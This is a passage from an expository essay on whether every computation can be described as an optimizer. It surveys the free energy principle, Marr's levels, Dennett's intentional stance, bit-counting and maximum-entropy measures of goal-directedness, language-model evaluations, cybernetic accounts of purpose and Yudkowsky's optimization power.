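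But the principle of least action only requires the action to be *stationary*, meaning that small changes to the path leave it the same to a first approximation. Height is stationary at the bottom of a valley, and also at the top of a mountain pass, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. A puck that slides without friction on a globe follows a great circle. If it goes from London to Paris the long way round, it still obeys Newton's laws, even though some neighbouring paths have a lower action. The puck's position, its velocity and the forces on it determine what it does next, so it doesn't have to compare paths. The end point appears only in the formula physicists use to describe the motion.

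### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle extends the claim to self-maintaining systems. It holds that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings over time behaves as if it were minimizing variational free energy, and so as if it were inferring the state of those surroundings. The principle started as a theory of the brain, and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) lists psychiatry, robotics, physics and economics among the fields where it has inspired work. Recent statements of the principle keep the "as if" qualification. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, says that the equations for such a system's behaviour can be rewritten as a descent on free energy, apart from a component that circulates without reducing it.

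Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, derive it in roughly four steps:

1. The state of a system changes through a regular drift plus random noise, and in the long run each state x has a fixed probability p(x). The *surprisal* of a state is −ln p(x), so rare states have high surprisal.
2. The drift then splits into a part that goes downhill on surprisal and a part that circulates without changing it, along with a correction term.
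3. The states fall into four groups: external, sensory, active and internal. The sensory and active states form a *Markov blanket*, which means that once their values are known, the internal states carry no further information about the external ones.
4. For every sensory state there is a probability distribution over the external states and a most probable internal state. Friston and colleagues pair these by definition, and treat the internal state as encoding the distribution. The encoded distribution then equals the posterior exactly, so free energy equals surprisal, and whatever descends one descends the other.

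A cup of tea that has stood in a room for hours illustrates the first two steps. Its temperature fluctuates slightly around 20 degrees, its most probable temperature and therefore the one with the lowest surprisal. If it warms to 20.1 degrees by chance, it tends to cool again, which lowers its surprisal. But the surprisal comes from the tea's own long-run behaviour, so it is a trivial loss by the definition used so far, although smoother than the 0-or-1 version.

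Friston and colleagues concede much of this. They call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological", compare it to the principle of least action, and deny that it is a falsifiable theory of how things behave. They answer "probably no" to the question of whether such a description is useful in itself, just as the principle of least action does not help anyone throw a ball. They think it becomes useful when a researcher adds a *generative model*, a specific account of how hidden causes produce what the system senses. For example, a researcher who proposes that a rat expects food on the left side of a maze can predict that it will go left, and the rat may go right instead. If the model is fixed in advance, free energy is a natural loss, and the claim that the rat minimizes it can be wrong.

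Critics have attacked both the interpretation and the mathematics. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, argues that the principle is a formal structure that doesn't describe any real system until a scientist interprets it. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish blankets used as statistical tools in a model from blankets that are real boundaries in the world, and argue that moving from one to the other requires extra assumptions. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) repeats the related warning that treating a system as literally performing inference risks confusing the model with the system it describes.

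*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) checks the principle's mathematics in the simplest systems that could satisfy it, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. The paper finds that the required conditions hold at the same time only if the agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically. Living things rarely meet this condition; an eye, for example, responds to the sun without affecting it.

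They also point out that the derivation uses the average drift for a given state of the blanket, but a real system's next move also depends on its history. In one of their examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average drift points away from it. They compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximizes its fitness on average, which reveals little about what any one organism will do.

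Defenders have replied to both kinds of criticism. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) responded to Aguilera and colleagues in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. Friston and colleagues explicitly exclude certain circulating flows across the blanket. They also derive a version of the independence condition for whole paths. This version follows from which states influence which, and needs no long-run distribution. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) defend the interpretation in *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy*. They argue that the principle is a theory of "inferences of inferences", so accusing its users of confusing map and territory is itself a fallacy. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) describes the principle as a map of any map that a physical system could hold, or that someone could make of the system.

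This may be a good defence of the principle as a modelling tool, but it doesn't support the objection. A modeller can describe the tea as inferring the temperature of the room, but the tea is only cooling. If Aguilera and colleagues are right, many systems don't fit even this "as if" description. If the defenders are right, it fits very widely, but without a generative model it mostly restates which states a system tends to occupy. Either way, the principle doesn't provide a natural loss for everything.

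### Which function and which procedure

The mean, the ReLU, softmax and Bayes' rule do minimize natural losses. The usual way to distinguish them from searches uses three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr described in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what function a system computes and why that function suits the task. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Every register adds up prices, but one might use decimal digits and another binary ones, and either could be made of gears or transistors.

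On this view, a natural loss belongs to the computational level. Squared error explains why someone would want the mean, but not how to calculate it. As with the four halving programs, adding and dividing gives the same result as a scoring loop or gradient descent, but only the loop and the descent use the loss. Similarly, multiplying and dividing by Bayes' rule gives the same posterior as lowering F step by step, but only the stepwise method uses F. The stronger objection fails if it infers that a procedure uses a loss because the function it computes minimizes one.

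Marr's levels also suggest that many everyday computations have natural losses because somebody has often done the minimization already. For example, the total squared error between a number m and the values 2, 3 and 7 has slope 6m − 24, which is zero when m is 4, their mean. The same calculation with letters instead of numbers gives the rule "add and divide", so a program that follows the rule doesn't have to do the minimization itself.

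Sometimes there may have been little or no minimization at any stage. Holme recalls a dispute over Zipf's law, a regular pattern in the frequencies of words. George Zipf attributed the pattern to speakers economizing on effort, and Benoit Mandelbrot turned this idea into a mathematical model. Herbert Simon then obtained similar distributions from a model of random growth in which nothing has a purpose. Holme accepts that there is some optimization in language, since common words tend to be shorter, but considers the effect far too weak to explain such an accurate law. Holme concludes that anyone who explains something by optimization has to show that optimization is happening.

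A defender of the objection might answer that only the function matters, so if two systems give the same output for every possible input, it makes no difference how they do it. This is a fair point about systems that do agree on every input, since they differ only in things like running time and what would happen if someone altered them. But nobody can test a complicated system on every input, and programs that agree on all the tested inputs can differ on others, as the four halving programs do for 22.

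A more serious difficulty is that a procedure can also have two descriptions. If the descent program used a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.25, its first step from 0 would go to 0 − 0.5(0 − b) = b/2. So the division program does the same as one step of gradient descent.

The mean has a similar ambiguity. A program that receives 2, 3 and 7 one at a time can keep a running average, which goes from 2 to 2.5 to 4. At the nth number x, it adds (x − m)/n to the current average m. This update is a convenient way to add and divide, and it is also gradient descent on ½(x − m)² with a step size of 1/n. Both descriptions are correct for every operation the program performs. Marr's distinction answers the stronger objection when the procedure is clear, as with a table or a scoring loop, but it gives no way to decide whether a running average is a calculation or gradient descent.

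## Whether the optimizing description is shorter or predicts better

Both descriptions of the running average are true, so we need another standard to choose between them. One proposal is usefulness. A system is then an optimizer only if describing it by an objective takes fewer words than describing it by rules, or predicts its behaviour better. The trivial loss should fail both tests, since it only restates what the system does.

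### The intentional stance

The proposal comes from the philosophy of mind. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we reason from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the stove. From the *design stance*, we assume it works as designed, which is enough to predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. A chess player can predict a computer's moves this way without knowing anything about its program. Perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are any good, and the computer will probably make one of them.

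Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires. He acknowledged that the strategy seems to work even on a lectern, which we could describe as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. He answered that this description gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, because we knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match. A trivial loss is likewise chosen to match behaviour we already know.

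### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a *device* by giving a rule that determines its next output from its inputs and outputs so far. The observer can also describe it as an *agent* by giving a utility function and working out the outputs on the assumption that the system tries to maximize that function.

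A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that plays well even without the program's search. Describing this network as a device takes a huge list of weights, while describing it as an agent takes only the goal of winning at Go.

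The calculation has four steps:

1. The observer gives each possible device a prior probability. In the general version, a device whose description takes ℓ bits gets 2^(−ℓ), so every additional bit halves the probability.
2. The observer does the same for the possible goals, and adds a model of mistakes. At each step the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.
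3. Each device and each agent assigns a probability to the observed behaviour. Averaging over all the devices, weighted by their priors, gives the probability of the behaviour if the system is a device. Averaging over the agents gives the corresponding probability for agents.
4. Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, gives the probability that the system is an agent.

The better a description predicts the behaviour, the fewer bits are needed to record that behaviour. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event to which the description assigns probability p, so an event with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits.

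Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they steered around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the triangle's last move and to what is in front of it: a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 combinations with four possible moves for each, or about 280 trillion fixed rules. The first time a combination comes up, all four moves are equally probable, and recording the move takes 2 bits. Recording the same move takes 1.3 bits the second time and 1 bit the third, so habits soon take few bits to record. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

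Converted from natural logarithms to bits, the results were:

| Movement | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To the blue balloon by a detour | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Along the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| At random, 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

A plain list of moves takes 2 bits per step. For the 25 steps in circles this is 50 bits, so the device description saves almost half, while the agent description is longer than the list. For the random walk the list takes 200 bits, and neither description improves on that. The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The detour took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the triangle still counts as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach by reacting to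 nearby squares. For the path along the walls, the paper's separate figure for the device's lead doesn't match the two scores, but the device leads by a wide margin on either.

These verdicts depend on which agents the observer considers. The agent description of the change of target takes 43.7 bits when agents may occasionally switch goals. If the goal has to stay fixed, it takes 132.9 bits, and the device description is shorter. The triangle that follows the walls might also be better described as an agent if "stay away from walls" were among the goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence, calling their definition of agency relative and the resulting probability subjective.

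### Counting the bits

The gridworld results don't count the length of the descriptions themselves, but the general version does. Suppose each character of a formula takes 8 bits. The rule for halving, b/2, has three characters and takes 24 bits. The natural loss, x²−bx, has five characters and takes 40 bits. So does the trivial loss, x≠b/2, which counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. Even if the instruction to find the lowest loss adds no bits, describing halving as a division is shorter than describing it as minimizing either loss.

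A trivial loss written this way is the rule plus two characters, so it can't be shorter than the rule. The same holds when the rule is a table. A table of 11 answers, each a whole number from 0 to 10, takes about 38 bits to store, and its trivial loss has to contain the whole table.

For a program that plans round trips through ten towns, the objective is a much shorter description than a table of the program's answers. Each map has 181,440 different round trips, so recording one answer takes about 17.5 bits. If each town can be at any of 10,000 points, there are about 10⁴⁰ maps, and a complete table would need more than 10⁴¹ bits. The phrase "the shortest round trip through all the towns" has 45 characters and takes 360 bits at 8 bits each, less than a table of answers for 21 maps.

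A reader of those words still has to find the trip. But a program that tries every trip and keeps the shortest takes fewer than 200 characters of Python, or 1,600 bits, so it is still shorter than a table of 92 maps. The program is a device in Orseau and colleagues' sense, because it is a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and it is also a search.

Orseau and colleagues discuss a general problem for the criterion. If the observer allows every possible program and ignores running time, describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, which encode an interpreter, a program that turns any goal into actions. On a long record, the extra bits may be too few to matter. They therefore consider a prior that also penalizes slow programs. This has the opposite risk. Everything may look like an agent, because the penalty covers the time devices spend planning but not the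 time agents do. To compensate, they suggest penalizing complex goals more heavily, for instance by counting every bit of the utility function twice. That may be a sensible correction, but it is also a setting the observer has to choose.

It is also hard to rule out the trivial loss by counting bits. Its description is only two characters longer than the shortest rule for the function, whatever that rule is. For the tour planner, that adds 16 bits to 1,600. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that simplicity doesn't single out an agent's true objective when the observer must also infer how rationally the agent pursues it. Describing the agent as perfectly rational, with the sole goal of doing exactly what it does, is about as simple as the correct account.

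Counting bits still answers the objection that everything is an optimizer, since many systems, including the division, take fewer bits to describe as devices than as agents. But it doesn't show which systems search. The scoring loop and the descent both search, but they count as devices because they behave exactly like the division. A printed atlas of the shortest trips for a million maps would count as an agent, although it is only a table.

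### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) keep Dennett's emphasis on prediction but drop the comparison with devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

In their simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, each equally often, and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so the observer needs a model of an agent that pursues the cheese imperfectly. MacDermott and colleagues consider all the ways of behaving that reach a given average utility, and choose the one with the highest entropy. This assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond how well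 it does. For a single decision, the result is softmax applied to the utilities:

p(d | s) = exp(β U(s, d)) / Σ exp(β U(s, d′)).

Here U(s, d) is the expected utility of option d in situation s, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best option. If the system has n options, its goal-directedness is

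MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ ln p(d | s) − ln(1/n) ],

where the average covers the choices the system actually makes. With several decisions in a row, the terms add up, and U is replaced by a value that takes later steps into account.

The best β for the mouse is ln 2, because exp(ln 2) = 2, exp(−ln 2) = ½, and 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of its choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because β can be negative.

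MEG is zero if the system chooses at random, since knowing the goal then doesn't help predict its choices. It is also zero if the system can't influence the utility. All ways of behaving then have the same average utility, so the one with the highest entropy is random choice, which is also what an observer would predict without knowing the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent gets 10 points for being on the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff squares along the top row and loses 1 anywhere else. A wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. The best policy (a rule for choosing moves) scored 37.8 on the measure with respect to these rewards. When they made the goal easier by extending it to two, three and four squares along each edge, the best policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They describe this as a decline, because an easy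 goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, although the score rose from 16.8 to 18.9 at the last step.

They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy. These scores stayed between 32 and 36 regardless of the goal's size. The policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the real rewards do. The search can miss the best utility function, so its scores are lower bounds. With a single goal square, for example, it averaged 34.3, below the 37.8 for the real rewards.

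Mistakes reduced the scores sharply. The score for the real rewards fell to 2.4 with 10 per cent random moves and to 0.20 with 50 per cent. The halving table suggests why the first drop is so steep. If all 11 inputs are equally common, a correct table scores ln 11, or about 2.40, for the loss x² − bx. The table with the typing error, which returns 0 for b = 14, scores only 0.42. Its one wrong answer has a loss 49 above the minimum. MEG assigns such a mistake a very low probability unless β is small, and a small β makes the ten correct answers hard to predict as well. Under Orseau and colleagues' model, where all wrong answers are equally probable, the same table would score 1.88. Random steps off a cliff also cause large losses, so they probably have the same effect in CliffWorld.

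MEG does not automatically exclude the trivial loss. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the observer may use any utility function. Even the table with the typing error scores 2.40 on its own trivial loss. They propose defining utility on variables other than the system's actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative.

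The remedy works for a mouse but not for a program that only prints a number, because the program has no further effects to measure. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about measuring a language model against the text it produces. The observer can still name a loss for the halving programs in advance, and then all four score the same.

### When the observer has the code

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objects that definitions of this kind stop working once we know a system's source code. Suppose we define an optimizer as something we can predict from its goal but can't usefully predict mechanically. Anyone who reads the code can compute the behaviour mechanically, so the system would no longer count as an optimizer for that reader, even though it hasn't changed. The scoring loop, for example, still chooses by score even if a reader can follow every operation.

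When descriptions are compared in bits, an observer who already has a program's code doesn't need to count the code's length. Suppose a chess program has a million characters of code, or 8 million bits, and the goal of winning narrows each move to eight equally likely candidates, so that specifying the move takes another 3 bits. Describing the program by its goal is then shorter for more than 2.6 million moves if the code's length counts, but the code is the shorter description from the first move if the observer already has it.

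Dennett had discussed an extreme version of this problem, suggested by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians with perfect physics could predict every movement on Wall Street without ever thinking of anyone as a buyer or seller. Dennett replied that they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker could order the same 500 shares with many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the market would react in the same way. Only someone who sees all these movements as the same order can see that pattern. In Dennett's view, we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

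This is a good reply to the charge that a system's status changes when someone reads its code. MEG compares predictions from a goal with random guesses, and reading the code changes neither. But Filan wants a definition that people can check by reading the code, without running a system that may be dangerous, and MEG doesn't provide one. He also doubts that brevity is the right test, because he thinks a system should still count as an optimizer if it falls short of its objective in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code.

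### Few options and lucky fits

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two problems for Orseau and colleagues' definition. The first concerns systems with very few possible behaviours. A mouse that sees cheese on one of two sides and moves to one of two sides can follow only four fixed rules. Two bits are enough to specify which rule it follows, so describing the mouse by its goal can hardly be any shorter.

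MEG doesn't require any saving, but it has a similar limit, since a single choice between two options can't score above 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over chance. On that reading, the low limit is reasonable, because one correct turn could easily be luck. A low score on a small problem then means only that there is little evidence for a goal, and the system may still have one.

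Kenton and colleagues illustrate another problem with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so an observer who considers only what it does might wrongly call it an agent. They instead define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects.

Whether the rock passes the earlier tests depends on how the observer describes it. If its behaviour is staying where it is, "it stays there" is at least as short as "it keeps the water back", so mentioning a goal doesn't shorten the description, as with Dennett's lectern. MEG is zero because the rock has only one option. If the observer instead treats the rock's size as the decision, with ten possible sizes of which only one blocks the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score of ln 10, or about 2.30. A stopper that a plumber chose to block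 the pipe gets the same score because it is the same size, although it came to be there in a different way.

### Whether the measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They argue for this with variations on the mouse example, some stronger than others.

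In one variation there is no cheese, so wandering about is as good as any other strategy. The mouse's MEG is therefore zero, the lowest possible score, although Rajcic and Søgaard say that MEG makes it goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the result depends on what counts as affecting the utility, but if both directions have the same utility, every way of behaving is equally good and the definition again gives zero.

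Their argument about granularity is much stronger. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or later, for its own sake or to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal produces another goal, and the same behaviour may fit both. In CliffWorld, for example, the best policy for the largest goal region scores 18.9 against the rewards that define that region, but 35.4 against the utility function the network found. An observer who trusted the higher score would attribute to the policy a narrower goal than the one MacDermott and colleagues computed it for.

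Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that react to each other. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be objective even if it is impractical to compute.

They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help either, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Linear and non-linear classifiers both did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't directly encode their goals, though they concede that the classifiers may be at fault. The result is weak evidence about what other methods could find, because they tried only two kinds of classifier on raw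 weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. This puts them closer to their opponents than their paper's title suggests. Orseau and colleagues already call agency relative, and Dennett treats the success of the stance as objective, but not the choice to adopt it. Observers who agree on the variables, the possible goals and the model of mistakes will calculate the same MEG, just as two people who agree on a car's route and speed will measure the same fuel consumption.

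None of these measures determines which variables to use. Someone who believes that every computation is an optimizer can choose the system's own outputs, and every deterministic system will then get the maximum score. The reason to reject that choice has to come from outside the measures, for instance from the requirement that the loss be natural.

### Language models

Researchers who study language models often avoid this difficulty by giving the model a goal and measuring how well it pursues it. The main problem is then to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given. They estimate those abilities separately, work out how well a model with them could do, and compare this with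 how well it actually does. They found that goal-directedness is fairly consistent across tasks and differs from task performance, and that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed. Because the researchers choose the goal before they see the behaviour, they can't fit a trivial loss to it afterwards, but they also can't discover a goal that nobody thought to name.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They asked it to reach a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference,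 as one would expect if the goal, rather than some accident of the layout, explains the moves.

Some of the model's mistakes followed a pattern. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. If we assume the model has only the stated goal, we have to treat these moves as errors. We can predict many of them by adding a weak preference for keys, but they would also fit a model that has learned that keys usually open something.

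Arghal and colleagues then trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read information from the model's activations. They recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that is wrong on the real grid may therefore be right on the model's map. An observer who knows only the grid and the moves can't distinguish such a move from a failure to pursue the goal. This is one reason Arghal and colleagues think behavioural tests are not enough.

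## Whether the outcome survives disturbance

Most of these tests use what a system does when left alone, but an observer can also disturb it. If someone moves a sleeping dog a few feet, it still finds its water bowl when it wakes up, but if someone moves a billiard ball mid-shot, the balls come to rest in different places. Perhaps an optimizer is a system that still reaches its result after a disturbance. Minimizing a trivial loss doesn't guarantee that a system would do this.

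### Torpedoes and clocks

The idea comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose by what an object does rather than how it is built. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

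Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They admitted this was vague, but they rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't move toward any particular final condition. A gun can fire at random, but a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own.

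The torpedo steers by *negative feedback*, using its remaining error to correct its course. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns too. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. They knew that some purposeful acts get no correction on the way, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for signals to travel from the snake's eyes to its brain and on to its muscles. They also knew that feedback can fail. A machine that overshoots its target and then turns back too hard will swing in wider and wider arcs, much as some patients with damage to the cerebellum spill a glass of water while raising it to their mouths.

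Gradient descent can fail in the same way, even though it uses the loss at every step. On the loss x² − 6x, a step of size s multiplies x − 3 by 1 − 2s. With a step size of 1.1 instead of the descent program's 0.25, each step moves x to the other side of 3 and a fifth farther away, so the program goes from 0 to 6.6, then to −1.32, and never reaches 3.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that these definitions exclude too little. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so by Taylor's reading a perfectly still object would be behaving whenever things moved around it. They had not defined "correlation", so he took it in its ordinary sense of some mutual relationship between two things. On that reading, a clock that breaks down at midnight has reached a definite correlation with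 midnight, and we could call midnight its goal. Such a goal is defined by wherever the object ended up, as the trivial loss is.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the 1943 essay. One of their examples, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car that chases a man. They thought it made no important difference to the analysis whether a person or mechanical controls steered the car. The example also suggests an answer about the clock, because the car would have gone left if the man had run left, while the clock would have broken down at the same moment whatever anyone called its goal. In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply removed some of his difficulties, but he thought fundamental questions remained.

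Two other writers defined goal-directedness partly by what would have happened in other circumstances. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), counted a response as directed at a goal if it would have suited a whole range of circumstances, not just those that occurred. Ernest Nagel developed a similar account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) for systems in which a change in one part would end some condition unless other parts changed to preserve it. When the air turns cold, for example, the blood vessels in a person's skin narrow and the muscles shiver, so the body stays at about 37 degrees. The broken clock fails this test because a slightly stronger spring would have kept it going past midnight, and nothing in the clock would have compensated.

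But a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the disturbance and the response to be independent of each other. The laws of mechanics fix the force on the ball once its position is known, whereas a body could be exposed to cold without shivering. It's doubtful whether this works, because a thermostat's wiring fixes its response to a given temperature just as firmly.

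### Optimization power in bits

Nagel's condition is either met or not, whereas Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a system optimizes. The observer ranks the possible outcomes by what the system supposedly prefers and counts how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. If there are N possible outcomes and n of them are at least that good, the system's *optimization power* is log₂(N/n) bits. An outcome that just makes the top thousandth scores about 10 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the probability of doing at least as well without an optimizer replaces n/N.

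For the loss x² − bx with b = 6, the answer 3 is better than the other ten possible outputs, so each of the four halving programs gets log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. A program that answered 4 would get 1.9 bits, because 2, 3 and 4 are all at least as good as 4. The table with the typing error returns 0 for b = 14, the worst of the 11 answers by this loss, so it gets 0 bits. By the table's own trivial loss, 0 is the single best answer, so the table gets the full 3.5 bits, as does every other program with 11 possible outputs on its own trivial loss.

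Yudkowsky set two conditions to guard against this. Knowing what a system wants must shorten the total description of what happens, and there must be no better description that doesn't mention wants. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that the coin wants to adds nothing. Both conditions compare descriptions, as Orseau and colleagues later did, and have the same difficulties. Yudkowsky also remarked that describing something as an optimizer is useful when we can disturb it so much that we can't predict its steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. That is close to Nagel's idea, although the formula doesn't include disturbances.

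The number of bits doesn't depend on how the system got its result. The scoring loop tests 11 candidates and the table tests none, but both get 3.5 bits. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gave the example of someone with two buttons, one for a perfect world and one for a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first shows vastly more optimization power. The reader also pointed out that the number of bits depends heavily on the default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if nobody optimizes, since a taco is much easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. The reader thought that working out the right default was more or less the whole problem.

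*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that also reflects how much better one outcome is than another. One candidate replaces the fraction of outcomes with a fraction of expected utility, measuring utility from the worst outcome. Suppose that three outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely by default. The best one accounts for two thirds of the expected utility, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening lowers the fraction to about a third and raises the score for achieving the best one to 1.58 bits. An outcome that never happens should not affect the score this much. The paper says that such an outcome can push the measure arbitrarily low, but by the paper's own definition the score rises towards Yudkowsky's.

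Another candidate, based on work by John Wentworth, turns utilities into probabilities with softmax and scores each action by the length of a code for its results. Each extra unit of expected utility then improves an action's score by exactly one bit. Measuring utility in pence instead of pounds multiplies the difference in bits between two actions by 100, although the preferences stay the same.

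In August 2023 the same researchers drew up a list of requirements for a measure of optimization:

1. Small changes in probabilities or utilities change the measure only slightly.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't change it.
3. Adding a constant to all the utilities doesn't change it.
4. It is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
5. It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
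6. For a random mixture of two actions, it is the weighted average of their two values.

They proved that a measure meets all six requirements if and only if it is expected utility, measured from the default level in some choice of units. They had also wanted the measure to be interesting in the way Shannon's measure of information is. They took the proof as fairly strong evidence that it can't be, though a clever choice of units might still be informative. Yudkowsky's bits meet only the second, third and sixth requirements. Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the sixth, so that an action gets credit only for the smallest change from the default that would have done as well.

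None of the six restricts where the utilities come from. Suppose we measure scores in units of the gap between the best and worst outcomes, and that all 11 answers are equally likely by default. For b = 6, the division program's answer then scores about 0.29 on x² − bx, because the average answer is already much better than the worst. It scores 0.91 on the program's trivial loss, so the program gets a higher score for producing whatever it produces than for halving the number.

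### Bottle lids, livers and a Go master

Yudkowsky compares an outcome with what would happen without the optimizer. In 2018 Daniel Filan criticized a broad type of definition based on this kind of comparison. Under such a definition, a system optimizes an objective if the objective is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or doing something random.

Filan's first counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski, is the lid of a water bottle. The lid keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, but it is just a rigid object, designed by somebody who wanted the water to stay in. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky could exclude the lid, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than any that mentions a goal.

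Filan's second counterexample is his own liver, which has no such simple description. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and it's hard to think of anything a liver could do, with the rest of the body as it is, that would make him much richer. So it seems to optimize his bank balance. One reader suggested that the liver is instead a health optimizer, because it affects his income only through his health. That sounds right, but it requires an account of when one effect is a means to another, and Filan suspected that such an account would have to refer to the computation inside the system.

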